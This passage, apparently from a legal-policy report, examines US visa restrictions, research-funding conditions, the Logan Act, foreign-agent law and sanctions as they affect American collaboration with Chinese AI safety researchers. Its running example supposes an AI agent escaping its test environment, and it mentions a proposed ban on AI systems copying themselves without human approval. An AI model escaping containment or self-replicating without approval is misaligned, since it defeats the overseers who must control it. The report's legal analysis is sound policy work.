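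Neither the organisations nor the fields appear on a public list. Zwetsloot, Weinstein and Fedasiuk (2021), in *Assessing the Scope of U.S. Visa Restrictions on Chinese Students*, assumed that the first test mainly covers eleven civilian universities on the Entity List and that the second covers all of science and engineering. On those assumptions, they estimated that the proclamation would block 3,000 to 5,000 students a year, or 16 to 27% of the Chinese students who start American graduate programmes in those subjects. They had low confidence in the figure and lacked the data to estimate how many researchers on J visas the proclamation would affect.

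The recorded numbers are smaller. The State Department had revoked more than 1,000 visas by September 2020, according to Reuters' *US has canceled more than 1,000 visas for Chinese nationals* (2020). VOA, the US government's broadcaster, later put refusals under the proclamation at about 2% of the visas issued to Chinese students. The visas issued include those for undergraduates, whom the proclamation does not cover. Nobody counts the graduates who never applied because they expected a refusal.

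The test is based on applicants' past affiliations. Because the proclamation sets no time limit, a person who left Tianjin University years before BIS listed it in December 2020 could fail. *Students hit out at US visa refusals* (Zhu, 2021), an article in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, describes a refusal note that gave attendance at Harbin Institute of Technology as the only reason. China Daily also quotes a Cornell vice-provost who complained to the Secretary of State about "unclear, localized interpretations" by consulates. The PIE News, which covers international education, reports that a doctoral student working on AI in transportation, who had lived in the United States since 2018, could not get a visa to return after visiting her family in China.

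The colleague in the running example works at an Entity List institute, so he would probably fail the test if he applied for a J visa to spend a semester in the researcher's laboratory. The proclamation does not cover a B-1 visa for a three-day conference, although a Mantis check could still delay it.

### The security case

Visa screening can limit the know-how that foreign researchers pick up in American laboratories. This transfer of know-how worried the Corson panel in 1982, and export law largely leaves it unrestricted. If the government wants to keep university research open, deciding who may enter the country is one of the few controls it has left.

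VOA cites the cases of Ye Yanqing, whom US prosecutors accused of hiding her rank in the Chinese army when she applied to study in Boston, and Zheng Zaosong, a cancer researcher who tried to take vials of biological material to China in his luggage. It also cites Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist convicted of lying about his Chinese ties. The proclamation is meant to prevent what Ye is accused of. Zheng's offence did not depend on any military connection, and Lieber, as an American, would not have been screened for a visa.

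Other cases collapsed in 2021, when the Justice Department dropped charges against five Chinese scientists accused of lying about military links on visa applications. The World (2021) reports that the decision followed an FBI report indicating that such offences often had no connection to technology theft. The National Foundation for American Policy, a research group, objected that the proclamation does not assess the risk each student poses, according to The PIE News (2021). A better screen would look at the applicant's own work and funding, but most consulates lack the time and technical knowledge for this, which probably explains why officials rely on a list of universities.

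### The measures of 2025 and 2026

On 28 May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the United States would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those with Communist Party connections or in critical fields. Nearly 280,000 Chinese students were in the country, according to the public broadcaster GPB. A day earlier Rubio had halted new student visa interviews worldwide, Fortune (2025) reported. Mass revocation did not follow, and within two weeks Trump announced that Chinese students would remain welcome as part of a trade deal with Beijing.

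The State Department still issued fewer student visas. Chinese nationals received 40,034 F-1 visas in the summer of 2025, down from 61,075 a year earlier, according to figures quoted in LaChance's *Student Visas From China and India Cut in Half Under Trump* (2026). The figures come from the Center for Immigration Studies, a think tank that favours lower immigration. Visas for Indians fell much further, by 62%, according to Sing Tao Headline's *美拒发签证10年新高华留学生大减34% 官媒抨国安为名搞限制* (2026), so general measures such as the interview halt probably mattered more than Rubio's threat. Xinhua's *U.S. revokes over 175,000 visas since Trump's second term began* (2026) reports the State Department's total of more than 175,000 visas revoked since January 2025. That total is also weak evidence of how many scientists were excluded, because the department attributes most of the revocations to encounters with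 the police.

The country bans affect Iranian scientists most. Proclamation 10949 of June 2025 and its successor, Proclamation 10998, rest on section 212(f) and since 1 January 2026 have fully or partly barred nationals of 39 countries. Iran is under the full ban, while China and Russia are not on the list. The State Department's *Suspension of Visa Issuance to Foreign Nationals* (2025) exempts participants in certain major sporting events but not scientists. A scientist can ask for a national-interest exception, but a consulate considers the request only after finding the applicant otherwise qualified and refusing the visa. The State Department's *25 State 55754* (2025), a cable to embassies, requires the head of the US mission to approve the request personally before it goes to Washington.

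At the end of 2026 Chinese scientists can still apply for US visas, but their position is less secure once they have them. Under a rule in force since 15 September, most new students and exchange scholars may stay for a fixed period, generally four years, instead of until they finish, according to Truthout's *Trump Administration Is Reviving a Visa Rule That Could Disrupt Higher Education*. Beijing has hinted at retaliation (Chen 2026, *China hints at retaliation after US tightens student and journalist visa rules*). Travellers with valid visas may also be turned back at the airport. In November a Chinese consulate warned that officers in Honolulu had searched travellers' devices, revoked their visas and deported them, according to Global Times' *Chinese consulate warns Chinese nationals of arbitrary questioning, detention risks*.

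Travel within the United States carries risks too. On 19 November immigration officers detained Eva Yi Xie, a Chinese-born neuroscience student at Princeton, at a Washington airport as she flew home from a conference. The government alleges that she overstayed a visa in 2016. Business Standard's *Chinese neuroscientist at Princeton detained by ICE at Washington airport* quotes her lawyer, who says a pending asylum claim lets her live and study in the country. Her case does not concern research security, but other Chinese scientists may think about it before flying to a meeting.

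### AI conferences

The State Department counts visa refusals by legal ground, so its figures do not show how many AI researchers missed conferences, but organisers' choice of venues gives some idea of the problem. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, added a site in Mexico City to its 2025 meeting in San Diego, partly because some participants had trouble getting visas. It chose Sydney as its main site for December 2026, with satellites in Paris and Atlanta. NeurIPS (2026) accepted 102 workshops, 26 of them in Atlanta.

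Even with three NeurIPS sites, a researcher may not get a place at one they can reach. Each accepted main-track paper guarantees one author a place at one site. If a site fills up, the conference allocates places partly at random, though it considers need. A Chinese author sent to Atlanta would need a US visa within a few weeks.

Some scientists stay away by choice. By spring 2026, 2,403 mathematicians from 76 countries had signed a petition to move the congress they hold every four years out of Philadelphia (Mulcrone, 2026, *Registration Lags as Math Scholars Look to Boycott Major Congress in U.S.*). The signatories feared for travellers' safety and objected to American wars, so the number does not measure visa trouble alone. The organisers kept the congress in Philadelphia.

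### Meeting without a US visa

The simplest alternative is to meet in a third country such as Singapore or Australia, but the host's visa rules can also keep researchers out. In 2019 Canada at first refused visas to more than a dozen African researchers due at NeurIPS in Vancouver. US export controls and sanctions still bind American participants wherever the meeting is held, and Chinese scientists may need their institute's permission to travel abroad.

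A third-country meeting can be riskier for a Chinese researcher who lives in the United States than for one who lives in Shanghai. If her visa has expired, she has to apply for a new one before she can return, and Proclamation 10043 applies to her again. She may be safer joining by video from the United States.

Americans can go to China instead, but that has become riskier for some of them. In June 2026 Chinese officers detained Min Zin, a US citizen who studies Myanmar, when he landed in Kunming for an academic workshop. China accuses him of espionage, which the US government denies, according to the Hindustan Times article *A U.S. scholar was invited to China. Then he vanished*. He had attended a conference in China without trouble eight months earlier.

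A treaty obliges the United States to admit people whom the UN invites to its New York headquarters on official business, and Proclamation 10043 expressly exempts them. A Chinese scientist advising the UN on AI could therefore have a legal claim to enter that he would lack for a university seminar. However, the United States does not always honour the treaty as the UN interprets it. In 2025 it refused visas to the Palestinian president and his delegation.

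Remote meetings do not require visas. Mandel addressed one of his American audiences by telephone in 1969, and a video call serves the same purpose better. The two scientists in the running example could talk this way every week, under the same export rules as their e-mails, but neither could watch the other run an experiment. They would also find it harder to build the trust needed for a private warning about a dangerous incident, because each would have to assume that officials might be listening.

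## Conditions on research funding

Scientists who meet only by video still need funding for their time, students and computers. At American universities that funding often comes from federal agencies, which attach conditions to it. If a condition bars work with a Chinese institute, the scientists cannot charge that work to the grant, even though it remains legal and BIS, OFAC and the consulates may have no objection to it.

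Universities mostly enforce these conditions themselves. Their officials certify compliance to the agency, and a knowingly false certification can lead to a suit under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses and lets whistleblowers sue on its behalf. A professor could in principle use other funding for a project the conditions forbid, but a laboratory may have several grants, and it is hard to prove afterwards which one paid for a student's time.

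### From NASA to other agencies

Congress passed the Wolf Amendment in 2011 and has renewed it in annual spending laws. It bars NASA and the White House science office from spending money on bilateral cooperation with the Chinese government or Chinese-owned companies. NASA can make an exception if it first certifies to Congress, after consulting the FBI, that the activity will not pass sensitive technology or data to China. Zhang (2026), in *OMB Proposes Broad Restrictions on International Research*, cites an analysis that found this requirement strongly discourages NASA's leaders from proposing joint projects, even useful ones.

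The amendment does not cover multilateral work, but NASA staff have sometimes acted as if it did. In 2013 they barred Chinese astronomers from a conference on the Kepler space telescope. Some American astronomers announced a boycott, Wolf himself told NASA that it had misread the law, and the agency let the Chinese astronomers reapply.

National Security Presidential Memorandum 33 (NSPM-33), which President Trump issued in January 2021 to strengthen research security, requires applicants for federal grants to disclose foreign jobs, foreign funding and membership of foreign talent programmes, through which governments recruit scientists working abroad. Institutions that receive more than $50 million a year in federal research money must run a security programme that covers foreign travel, cybersecurity and staff training. NSPM-33 does not forbid working with a Chinese co-author, but agencies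 can later act on the foreign ties that applicants disclose.

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 bars scientists who take part in a "malign foreign talent recruitment program" from being senior members of projects funded by federal research agencies. To count as malign, a programme must have a sponsor that is linked to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or that the Pentagon has listed. It must also impose an improper term, such as a duty to hide the appointment or to hand over intellectual property without permission. Writing a paper with a Chinese colleague does not count as taking part in such a programme, and the Act expressly protects publication, open conferences and reciprocal research projects unless a listed institution or programme pays for or organises them.

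The Pentagon's list takes its name from section 1286 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2019. Congress first asked the Pentagon to help universities protect defense research, and later required it to name foreign institutions involved in improper technology transfer and similar conduct. The first list appeared in 2023. It had much more effect once Congress barred the Pentagon from paying for fundamental research with listed institutions.

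### The audit of 30 universities

In August 2026 the Pentagon gave 30 universities two weeks to review their ties to institutions on the Section 1286 list. It announced the results on 19 October, according to Global Times' *MOFCOM slams US curbs on research ties with China, vows necessary countermeasures*. All 30 had dealt with the relationships it identified, and together they had taken more than 80 "termination-related actions". Some of these were precautionary and involved institutions not on the list.

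The Pentagon gave no breakdown of the 80, so outsiders cannot tell how many were precautionary, what the projects studied or whether any had leaked anything. In the statement, which The St. Kitts Nevis Observer reprinted, it praised seven universities, including Penn State and Virginia Tech, for doing more than "minimum compliance", thereby encouraging over-compliance. A professor whose university ends a lawful partnership as a precaution also has no agency decision to challenge.

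In October Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, asked the Pentagon to add 58 Chinese schools and 62 laboratories to the list, according to Reuters' *Lawmaker calls for US research funding curbs on more Chinese schools*. Several of these institutions work on AI, and the schools include Tsinghua University. On 23 October China's Commerce Ministry accused Washington of "coercing US research institutions to take sides" (Reuters' *China says US should stop discriminatory measures against Chinese research institutions*) and promised unspecified measures to protect Chinese institutions.

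### The National Science Foundation's notice

The National Science Foundation (NSF) used to weigh the risks of each project. In 2024 Rebecca Keiser, then its head of research security, introduced a framework for doing so and warned against being "fixated on achieving zero risk". Mervis (2026), in *New NSF Policy Would Ban Most Collaborations With Chinese Scientists*, reports that NSF has now replaced this approach with a ban.

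On 8 July 2026, NSF announced in a letter to grantees, *Prohibition on Collaborations with Restricted Entities*, that scientists may not spend NSF money on research with an institution on a US restricted-party list or with that institution's employees. Senior members of a project also may not hold a post at such an institution or accept research support from it during the award, even if the outside work is unrelated to the NSF project.

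Ohio State University counts twelve lists in the notice, including the Entity List, the Section 1286 list, and lists kept by the Treasury, the State Department and the customs service. The University of California, San Francisco, reminds its staff that these lists rest on different laws and serve different purposes. BIS uses the Entity List to control exports, but NSF would treat an institute's listing as a reason not to fund any work with the institute.

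Hundreds of leading Chinese universities and laboratories are on the lists. Inside Higher Ed's *NSF Won't Fund Research Involving Chinese Scientists* (2026) names Nanjing University and the University of Science and Technology of China. Tsinghua is notably absent. NSF has not defined "collaboration", and the law firm Steptoe warns that the term could cover joint papers, visiting scholars and shared data. The University of Rochester's *NSF Policy Restricting Collaborations with Certain Foreign Entities* warns professors that the ban will affect work with the university's former researchers.

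NSF plans to apply the ban in fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, once its new guidance for grantees takes effect. On 5 November, Inside Higher Ed's *Coalition Warns Congress That Trump Is Changing Grant Rules* (2026) described NSF's rules as proposed, so the ban had probably not started by then. It is unclear whether the ban will apply to existing NSF grants.

### The budget office's rule

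On 29 May 2026, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) proposed much wider restrictions in *Regulation for Federal Financial Assistance*. Section 200.220 would bar grantees from using federal award money for "a bilateral or multilateral collaboration, agreement, program, or activity" with a covered foreign partner, according to the text on LexBlog. Zhang explains that covered partners are those in foreign adversaries, in "countries of particular concern" and in countries under US sanctions or other national security restrictions. A statute or a political appointee could authorise exceptions.

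OMB said the rule would set one standard for all agencies and cited the Wolf Amendment as an example. But the Wolf Amendment does not restrict multilateral projects, and OMB's rule would. Stand Up for Science, an advocacy group that opposes the rule, argues that one Chinese member could force federally funded Americans out of a large international consortium. Its policy director, Cole Donovan, thinks the rule could even cover allies, because the Biden administration placed chip export restrictions on 17 EU countries. That is the widest possible reading, and OMB could exclude it with a clearer definition.

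Other provisions would affect scientists even if they have no foreign partner. Grantees could pay publication fees only if a statute required it or the agency approved each case in advance, according to a legal summary on Mondaq (2026). They could pay for a conference only if the agency had approved it and written it into the award, even if the conference was announced after the award (Vergano 2026, *White House proposes new rules giving political appointees final say*). Agencies could also end a grant that they judged no longer served the national interest.

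Stand Up for Science also claims that the restrictions would disqualify grant-funded work from the fundamental-research exclusion. This seems right only for some grants. A condition that bars people of certain nationalities from a project can put the project's unpublished results under the EAR, but a rule against paying a journal's fee still lets the author publish elsewhere.

Congress passed a stopgap spending law that bars OMB from finalising this rule or a substantially similar one through 11 December 2026 (The Legal 500's *Preparing For The Next Phase Of Uniform Guidance* (2026)). The Senate passed the law by 90 votes to 6 and the House by 370 to 48, and Trump signed it on 2 September (Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026)). These margins overstate the opposition to the rule, because most members who voted for the law did so to keep the government open.

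At the start of December, Congress had not agreed on what would follow the stopgap. According to Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026), OMB has requested another stopgap until 31 March. The rule's fate depends on whether Congress repeats the block. Rosa DeLauro, who is in line to chair the House Appropriations Committee when Democrats take over in January, insists that any final spending deal include the block (Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026)). OMB consulted Tribal governments in November, which suggests it still intends to finish the rule.

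Agencies may not need to wait for OMB. More than 100 organisations complained to Congress on 5 November that NSF and the Education Department had proposed rules mirroring OMB's rule, and that NASA, the Energy Department and others were copying parts of it into their own grant policies.

| Measure | What it stops | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Wolf Amendment | NASA and White House science office spending on bilateral work with China's government or Chinese-owned companies | In force |
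| CHIPS and Science Act | Federal research awards to members of malign talent programmes | In force |
| Section 1286 funding ban | Pentagon money for fundamental research with listed institutions | In force |
| NSF notice | NSF-funded work with institutions on twelve lists, and outside posts at them | Announced, probably not yet applied |
| OMB rule | Federal award money for collaboration with whole countries | Proposed; blocked through 11 December |
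| Moolenaar's bill | All work with listed institutions by holders of federal grants | Introduced in May |

### New readings of old conditions

An agency can also tighten a condition without rewriting it. Since 2003, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, has required approval for any "foreign component", meaning a significant part of the work done outside the United States. *Science agencies reportedly restricting international collaboration* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) says NIH asked some grantees to remove papers with foreign co-authors from their annual reports. One NIH institute reportedly wanted universities to promise that the papers' American authors would not work with those co-authors again.

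NASA has reportedly told some grantees that papers with co-authors in China may violate the Wolf Amendment, and that the grantees could be sued under the False Claims Act. NASA denies adopting a new interpretation of the amendment. Northwestern University nevertheless advises its researchers that people connected to a Chinese institution, whatever their nationality, may not take part in NASA-funded work.

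Neither agency has published new guidance, according to SEJ's *US Researchers Face New Limits On Publishing With Foreign Collaborators*, which summarizes a report in Science. Officials have been contacting grantees one by one, so the evidence is mainly what recipients and universities have told reporters. If these accounts are accurate, the change reaches far beyond China, because 30% of the papers that NIH funded in 2017 had both American and foreign authors. Researchers might also leave a foreign colleague's name off a paper to avoid trouble, which would break ordinary authorship rules.

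### The case for conditions

Some American scientists have used public grants dishonestly. Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist whose laboratory was funded by the Pentagon and NIH, hid from both that Wuhan University of Technology had agreed to pay him up to $50,000 a month under a Chinese talent programme. Song Guo Zheng, a rheumatologist at Ohio State University, pleaded guilty in 2020 to lying on applications so that he could use about $4 million of NIH money to build up Chinese expertise in his field, and was later sentenced to 37 months in prison. The FBI claims that Chinese talent programmes reward members for taking technology to China.

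Other prosecutions failed. The Justice Department dropped its case against Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in 2022, and in 2024 an appeals court reversed the last conviction of Feng Tao, a chemist at the University of Kansas. Lieber and Zheng concealed their Chinese ties, and NSPM-33 and the CHIPS and Science Act deal with concealment directly. Their cases are a much weaker justification for the NSF notice, which would stop a scientist from working openly with a listed university on research that both sides intend to publish.

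Supporters of the notice argue that public money should not pay for work with institutions that threaten national security or abuse human rights. Moolenaar calls this principle "straightforward", and his bill would apply it to all federal agencies (House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar*). A fixed list is also easier for a university to follow than a risk assessment for each project. Their argument is strongest for institutes that work for the Chinese military, since the government has already judged them dangerous, and weaker for a large university that was listed because of one department.

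Scientific bodies mostly accept the aim of research security but object to the means. FASEB, a federation of biology societies, supports that aim in NSF's draft guidance but warns that several provisions could undermine the draft's goals (Neely, 2026). The American Council on Education (2026), which represents universities, objects that the same draft widens the definition of a malign talent programme beyond what Congress wrote. The Association of American Universities (AAU, 2026) asked OMB to revise its rule, publish a new draft and give universities at least a year to comply. According to Global Times, AAU vice president Tobin Smith argues that some members of Congress still picture a Cold War in which the United States led most fields.

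The Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours restraint in foreign policy, told OMB that its rule would cause "near-complete decoupling" of American and Chinese science and that OMB had given no detailed justification for it. According to China Daily, a Washington Post analysis of 50,000 public comments found that at least 88% opposed the rule. The commenters were not a random sample, so this is weak evidence of what scientists as a whole think.

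### Which AI safety projects the conditions reach

Export law depends mainly on what information a scientist shares, while the NSF ban depends on who the partner is. The researcher in the running example could not use an NSF grant to write a glossary of AI incidents with her colleague at the Entity List institute, although Bucknall and colleagues consider agreed protocols among the safest subjects for rivals to work on together. She could use the same grant for a riskier project, developing a test of hacking ability with a professor at Tsinghua, as long as Tsinghua stays off the lists and the work complies with the EAR. OMB's rule would stop both projects because it covers all of China.

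In 2023 NSF launched Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a $20 million AI safety programme run with the charitable funder Open Philanthropy. But companies and private donors support much of the field, and neither the NSF ban nor OMB's rule covers a project paid for entirely with their money. If a donor funded the researcher's work with her colleague, she could legally do it in her own time and on separate computers. She could not accept money or an unpaid post from his institute while she held an NSF award, and her university might still forbid the project to protect its other grants.

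Moolenaar's bill would close this route by barring grant holders from working with listed institutions, whoever funds the work. This ban would be easier to challenge in court, because the Supreme Court held in 2013 that the government may decide which activities its grants support but may not use a grant to control what the recipient says outside the funded programme. Joint research is not only speech, so the outcome is uncertain. Grantees would also have to choose the right court. Following a dispute over cancelled diversity grants, those in the western states can go to an ordinary federal court if they claim that an agency punished a viewpoint, while most other claims belong in the Court of Federal Claims (The Legal 500's *DEI-Related Grant Terminations Remain Blocked After Supreme Court Declines To Review* (2026)).

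Funding conditions are less likely to block warnings than any other part of the exchange. The NSF ban probably does not apply to telling a colleague that an AI agent has escaped from its test environment, because that is hard to describe as research collaboration. OMB's wording is broader and includes any "activity" with a covered partner, so a cautious university might not let staff paid from federal grants give such a warning during working hours.

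Meetings after an incident would be harder to fund. If American and Chinese researchers agreed to meet in Singapore within two weeks of a serious failure, an American could not charge the flight to a federal grant under OMB's rule, because no award could have named an unplanned meeting. A private donor could pay instead. Officials could also go, because the rule covers awards to outside organisations, not the government's own travel.

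## Private talks with foreign officials and the Logan Act

If a Chinese official attends the researchers' meeting in Singapore, critics may bring up the Logan Act of 1799, even if a private donor pays for the meeting. Under the Act, an American who conducts unauthorised diplomacy can go to prison for up to three years, but prosecutors have never won a conviction. Americans who meet Chinese AI experts run more serious risks under export-control and sanctions law, and some risk under the rules on foreign agents.

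### Logan's trip to France

In 1798 the United States and France were fighting an undeclared war at sea. George Logan, a doctor from Pennsylvania, sailed to France on his own initiative with a letter of introduction from Vice President Jefferson, who led the opposition to President Adams. He came home saying the French wanted peace. Adams and his allies believed Logan had encouraged the French to wait for a friendlier government, and Congress passed the Logan Act in January 1799.

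The Justice Department's *The Logan Act* (2020), a legal opinion written for the Attorney General, describes the only two indictments under the Act. In 1803 a grand jury charged Francis Flournoy, a Kentucky farmer, over a newspaper article advocating a separate western nation allied with France. He apparently fled, and the case stopped there. In 1852 a grand jury charged Jonas Levy, who had written to the president of Mexico, urging him to reject a treaty that favoured Levy's rivals in a railway project. Prosecutors dropped the case when the Mexican president would not hand over the letter.

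Politicians still accuse each other of breaking the Act. *Logan Act Nonenforcement* (Rice, 2018) examines the case of Michael Flynn, President Trump's first national security adviser, who spoke to the Russian ambassador before Trump took office. Obama administration officials privately thought a conviction would be "daunting" to secure because the Act had gone unused for so long.

The Act's constitutionality is also doubtful. In 1964 a federal court in New York called the words "defeat" and "measures" vague, but it did not have to rule on the point. The Congressional Research Service's *The Logan Act* (2018) adds that the Act restricts speech according to its content, so the government would have to show that the restriction was necessary to achieve a compelling interest. The Justice Department supported repeal in 1978. Its 2020 opinion defended the Act, arguing that the need to prove intent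 protects people from breaking the law by accident and that Americans remain free to say anything in public. This is the executive branch's view of its own powers, and no court has tested it.

Both analyses discuss *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training and advising foreign terrorist groups, even for peaceful purposes. The Justice Department reads the decision as supporting the Logan Act. The Congressional Research Service is less sure, because the terrorism law came with detailed findings about the danger and the Logan Act did not.

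The government can also use the Act without going to court. In 1917 the State Department refused passports to Americans who wanted to attend a socialist peace conference in Stockholm, and the Secretary of State warned that going would violate the Act. An administration that disliked an AI dialogue might try something similar, although a modern court would probably examine its reasons more closely.

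### Who takes part in AI dialogues

Diplomats call talks between private experts "Track 2", to distinguish them from official negotiations. Several such talks have dealt with AI. In 2019, the Brookings Institution (a Washington think tank) and a security centre at Tsinghua University began a series on military uses of AI, with retired officials and officers among the participants.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior scientists, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao. The group first met in England in October 2023, and later in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. In their joint statement from Beijing, the participants proposed limits that no AI system should cross, such as a ban on copying itself without human approval. In the Venice statement, they called on governments to prepare together for AI emergencies.

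Companies have taken part more quietly. In 2024 the press revealed that staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere had met Chinese experts twice in Geneva in 2023. A private mediation group arranged the meetings, and the White House reportedly knew about them. The Chinese experts came from Tsinghua and other state-backed institutions, and the large Chinese technology companies reportedly did not attend.

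### The Act applied to an AI meeting

A prosecutor would have to prove every element of the offence.

| Element | The Justice Department's reading | A typical AI Track 2 meeting |
|---|---|---|
| A US citizen | Covers citizens only, but anyone who helps one to break the law is also liable | Present |
| No authority from the United States | Only the executive branch can give authority, and it can do so informally | Present unless officials have approved the talks |
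| Correspondence with a foreign government, its officer or its agent | Covers spoken and written messages directed at officials, but not articles or speeches to the public | Present if a serving official attends; unclear for a professor at a state university |
| Intent to influence that government in a dispute with the United States, or to defeat US measures | Covers any matter that the two governments are negotiating; a "measure" must be a specific policy | Usually absent |

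The intent requirement is the main obstacle to a prosecution. Scientists who compare test methods or agree on what to call an AI incident are not trying to change Chinese policy in a dispute with the United States. The Justice Department used similar reasoning in 1962 about private talks to free prisoners Cuba had captured in the Bay of Pigs invasion. It advised that the talks were lawful because the United States and Cuba had no dispute over the prisoners and were not negotiating about them.

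This defence has become weaker for AI since Washington and Beijing agreed in September 2026 to hold official talks on the subject. The Justice Department reads the Act to mean that even friendly negotiations can involve a "controversy", and that it doesn't matter whether the private citizen means to help or hinder the American side. An American who privately urged a Chinese official to accept Washington's proposal for incident reporting could therefore meet the Act's intent requirement. The case would be clearer for one who advised the official on how to get around US chip controls.

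Organisers can address most of the Logan Act risk by telling the State Department about a meeting beforehand and asking whether it objects. In 1961 a Justice Department lawyer thought private negotiations with Cuba "might be of doubtful legality" if President Kennedy had not indicated that he had no objection. The White House reportedly knew about the Geneva meetings, which might not amount to permission but would make a prosecution hard to explain to a jury.

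### Controlled technology and foreign agents

Export controls apply to what Americans say at these meetings, wherever they take place. The allowance for open conferences rarely helps, because Track 2 meetings are usually invitation-only. A university scientist can often rely on the exclusion for fundamental research, but an engineer who describes how his company's unreleased model resists attack probably cannot.

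The host's legal status may also change. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence hosted the scientists' dialogue in March 2024, and BIS added the academy to the Entity List a year later. Organisers therefore have good reason to check participants' employers against the lists again just before a meeting, and to ask speakers to keep to material they are free to publish.

The Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 (FARA) becomes relevant mainly when an American comes home. It requires people who do certain work in the United States, including political activity, for a foreign government or organisation to register with the Attorney General and disclose the relationship. Doing such work at a foreign party's request can be enough to create that relationship, even without payment. Deliberately failing to register is a crime, and courts have repeatedly upheld the law.

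FARA exempts genuine academic and scientific work, but not political activity on a foreign party's behalf. The American researcher would not have to register just for discussing test methods with her colleague. She might have to if his institute asked her to press congressional staff to relax chip controls and she agreed. A separate statute makes it a crime to act in the United States under a foreign government's direction or control without notifying the Attorney General. Participants can avoid most of these legal problems by presenting a meeting's recommendations as their own and declining to lobby at the other side's request.

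### Expert advice to the International Criminal Court

Sanctions are a greater danger to the talks themselves, because advice can count as a banned service. The clearest evidence comes from Americans who advised the International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries people for war crimes and similar offences. The United States is not a member. In February 2025 President Trump responded to the court's arrest warrants for Israeli leaders with an order under IEEPA, the 1977 sanctions statute. The order imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, then the chief prosecutor, and banned Americans from providing services "by, to, or for the benefit of" him.

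Two groups of Americans sued that April. Matthew Smith and Akila Radhakrishnan, human rights advocates who had given Khan's office evidence and legal analysis, sued in Maine, and the law professors Gabor Rona and Lisa Davis sued in New York. In *Rona v. Trump* (2025), Judge Jesse Furman wrote that, because of the order, Davis had stopped advising Khan's office on gender-based crimes, withdrawn a publication and cancelled a podcast, and Rona no longer expressed certain opinions about the court even in his own classes. Violating the order carried up to twenty years in prison, though OFAC had not begun proceedings against any of the plaintiffs.

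OFAC's regulations for these sanctions repeat the exemption for informational materials, but the professors dropped their claim that the order violated it and relied on the Constitution. Furman held that the order restricted speech because of its content, without enough evidence of a security need, and on 30 July 2025 he permanently barred the government from enforcing it against them. According to Global Sanctions' *US district court judgments on First Amendment freedom of speech rights* (2025), he also rejected the argument that they could have applied for a license, because having to ask the government for permission to speak was part of the harm.

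The Maine court had issued a preliminary order in favour of Smith and Radhakrishnan twelve days earlier. The ACLU's *Smith v. Trump* shows that the Maine case is still open. On 28 September 2026 the judge refused to dismiss it, the government filed its answer in October, and a motion for more time followed in November. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Rona v. Trump* lists the New York case as closed since August 2025.

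These victories protect only the four people who sued. Just Security's *New International Criminal Court Sanctions and the Threat to U.S. Democracy*, which Davis wrote, reports that by late August 2026 the United States had sanctioned nine of the court's eighteen judges. Two advocacy groups asked OFAC whether their planned work was lawful, received no reply, and sued in July. Four more organisations sued in August to have the sanctions regime struck down for everyone.

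Institutions have been cautious too. After Washington sanctioned Francesca Albanese, a UN expert on the Palestinian territories, Georgetown and Columbia cut ties with her, according to the court opinion in the ACLU's *Plaintiffs' Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2026). A scholarly association worried that hosting her in an online event would break the law. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *The ICC Sanctions and the Exchange of Ideas Across Borders* says the institute asked the Treasury for assurance in October 2025, and reports a "significant victory for free speech" two months later.

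Albanese's husband and daughter won a preliminary order against the sanctions on her in May 2026, but an appeals court suspended it. Two of its judges suggested that the First Amendment may not protect her, because she is a foreigner acting abroad. A Chinese scientist in Shanghai would have the same difficulty in challenging his own listing. His American colleague would have a better claim, because the restriction would fall on her own speech.

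The government would have a stronger case for restricting speech to a Chinese military laboratory than it had for restricting speech to the ICC. Citing *Humanitarian Law Project*, it could argue that even friendly advice would help the laboratory build more dependable weapons. The judges in the ICC cases objected that the order also banned speech unrelated to the warrants that prompted it. That objection would help an American who had only warned of an accident, but it would do much less for someone who had spent months helping the laboratory improve its models.

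### Warning the colleague

The Logan Act should not stop the American researcher in the running example from telling her colleague that an AI agent has escaped from its test environment. Even if his institute counted as part of the Chinese government, she would be trying to prevent harm, not to influence Beijing in a dispute.

The answer is less certain if the governments are already arguing about the incident. Suppose Washington blames a Chinese laboratory for the escape and is pressing Beijing to shut it down. If she asked her colleague to persuade his ministry to refuse, she would come close to the conduct Congress meant to prohibit in 1799. She could instead describe the facts and leave the demands to diplomats, or publish the warning, since public statements fall outside the Act. If the escaped agent had damaged her own computers, she could also complain directly to the Chinese government,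 because the Act exempts citizens who seek redress for an injury to themselves.

Sanctions could delay the warning much longer if OFAC had put the institute on the SDN List and the researcher wanted to add advice on repairs. Rona and Davis waited three and a half months for a ruling, and a warning about an escaped agent could be useless within days. Her university could ask OFAC in advance which kinds of warning it considers lawful, but the two advocacy groups got no reply, which suggests the university might not get one either.

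Foreign-agent law may apply if the colleague replies and asks her to tell the Commerce Department what his institute has found, because she might then be representing a foreign organisation before US officials. A prosecution over one technical message seems very unlikely, but she could avoid the question by giving the officials his contact details so he can tell them himself.

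## Government exchange agreements and their suspension

Two governments can also sponsor scientific contact by agreeing to receive each other's researchers. The United States made such agreements with the Soviet Union from 1958 and with China from 1979. These agreements brought together scientists who could not otherwise have met, but officials on either side could stop the visits quickly. American officials stopped many of them after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979.

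### What an agreement adds

Exchange agreements arranged visas, travel and host laboratories for scientists, which a legal exemption does not do. In the Soviet programmes, the sending country usually chose the visitors and paid their fares, while the host country approved them, issued the visas, found them an institute and paid their living costs. The agreements also gave Soviet scientists evidence that their own government wanted the contact, without which they could not leave the country.

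US presidents can make exchange agreements without a Senate vote. The agreements do not override Acts of Congress, and their texts normally make cooperation subject to each country's laws. An American laboratory could therefore still need a license to show a Soviet guest controlled technology. Every visit also requires official action, such as issuing a visa or releasing money, so officials can halt a programme by withholding either.

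### The US–Soviet agreements

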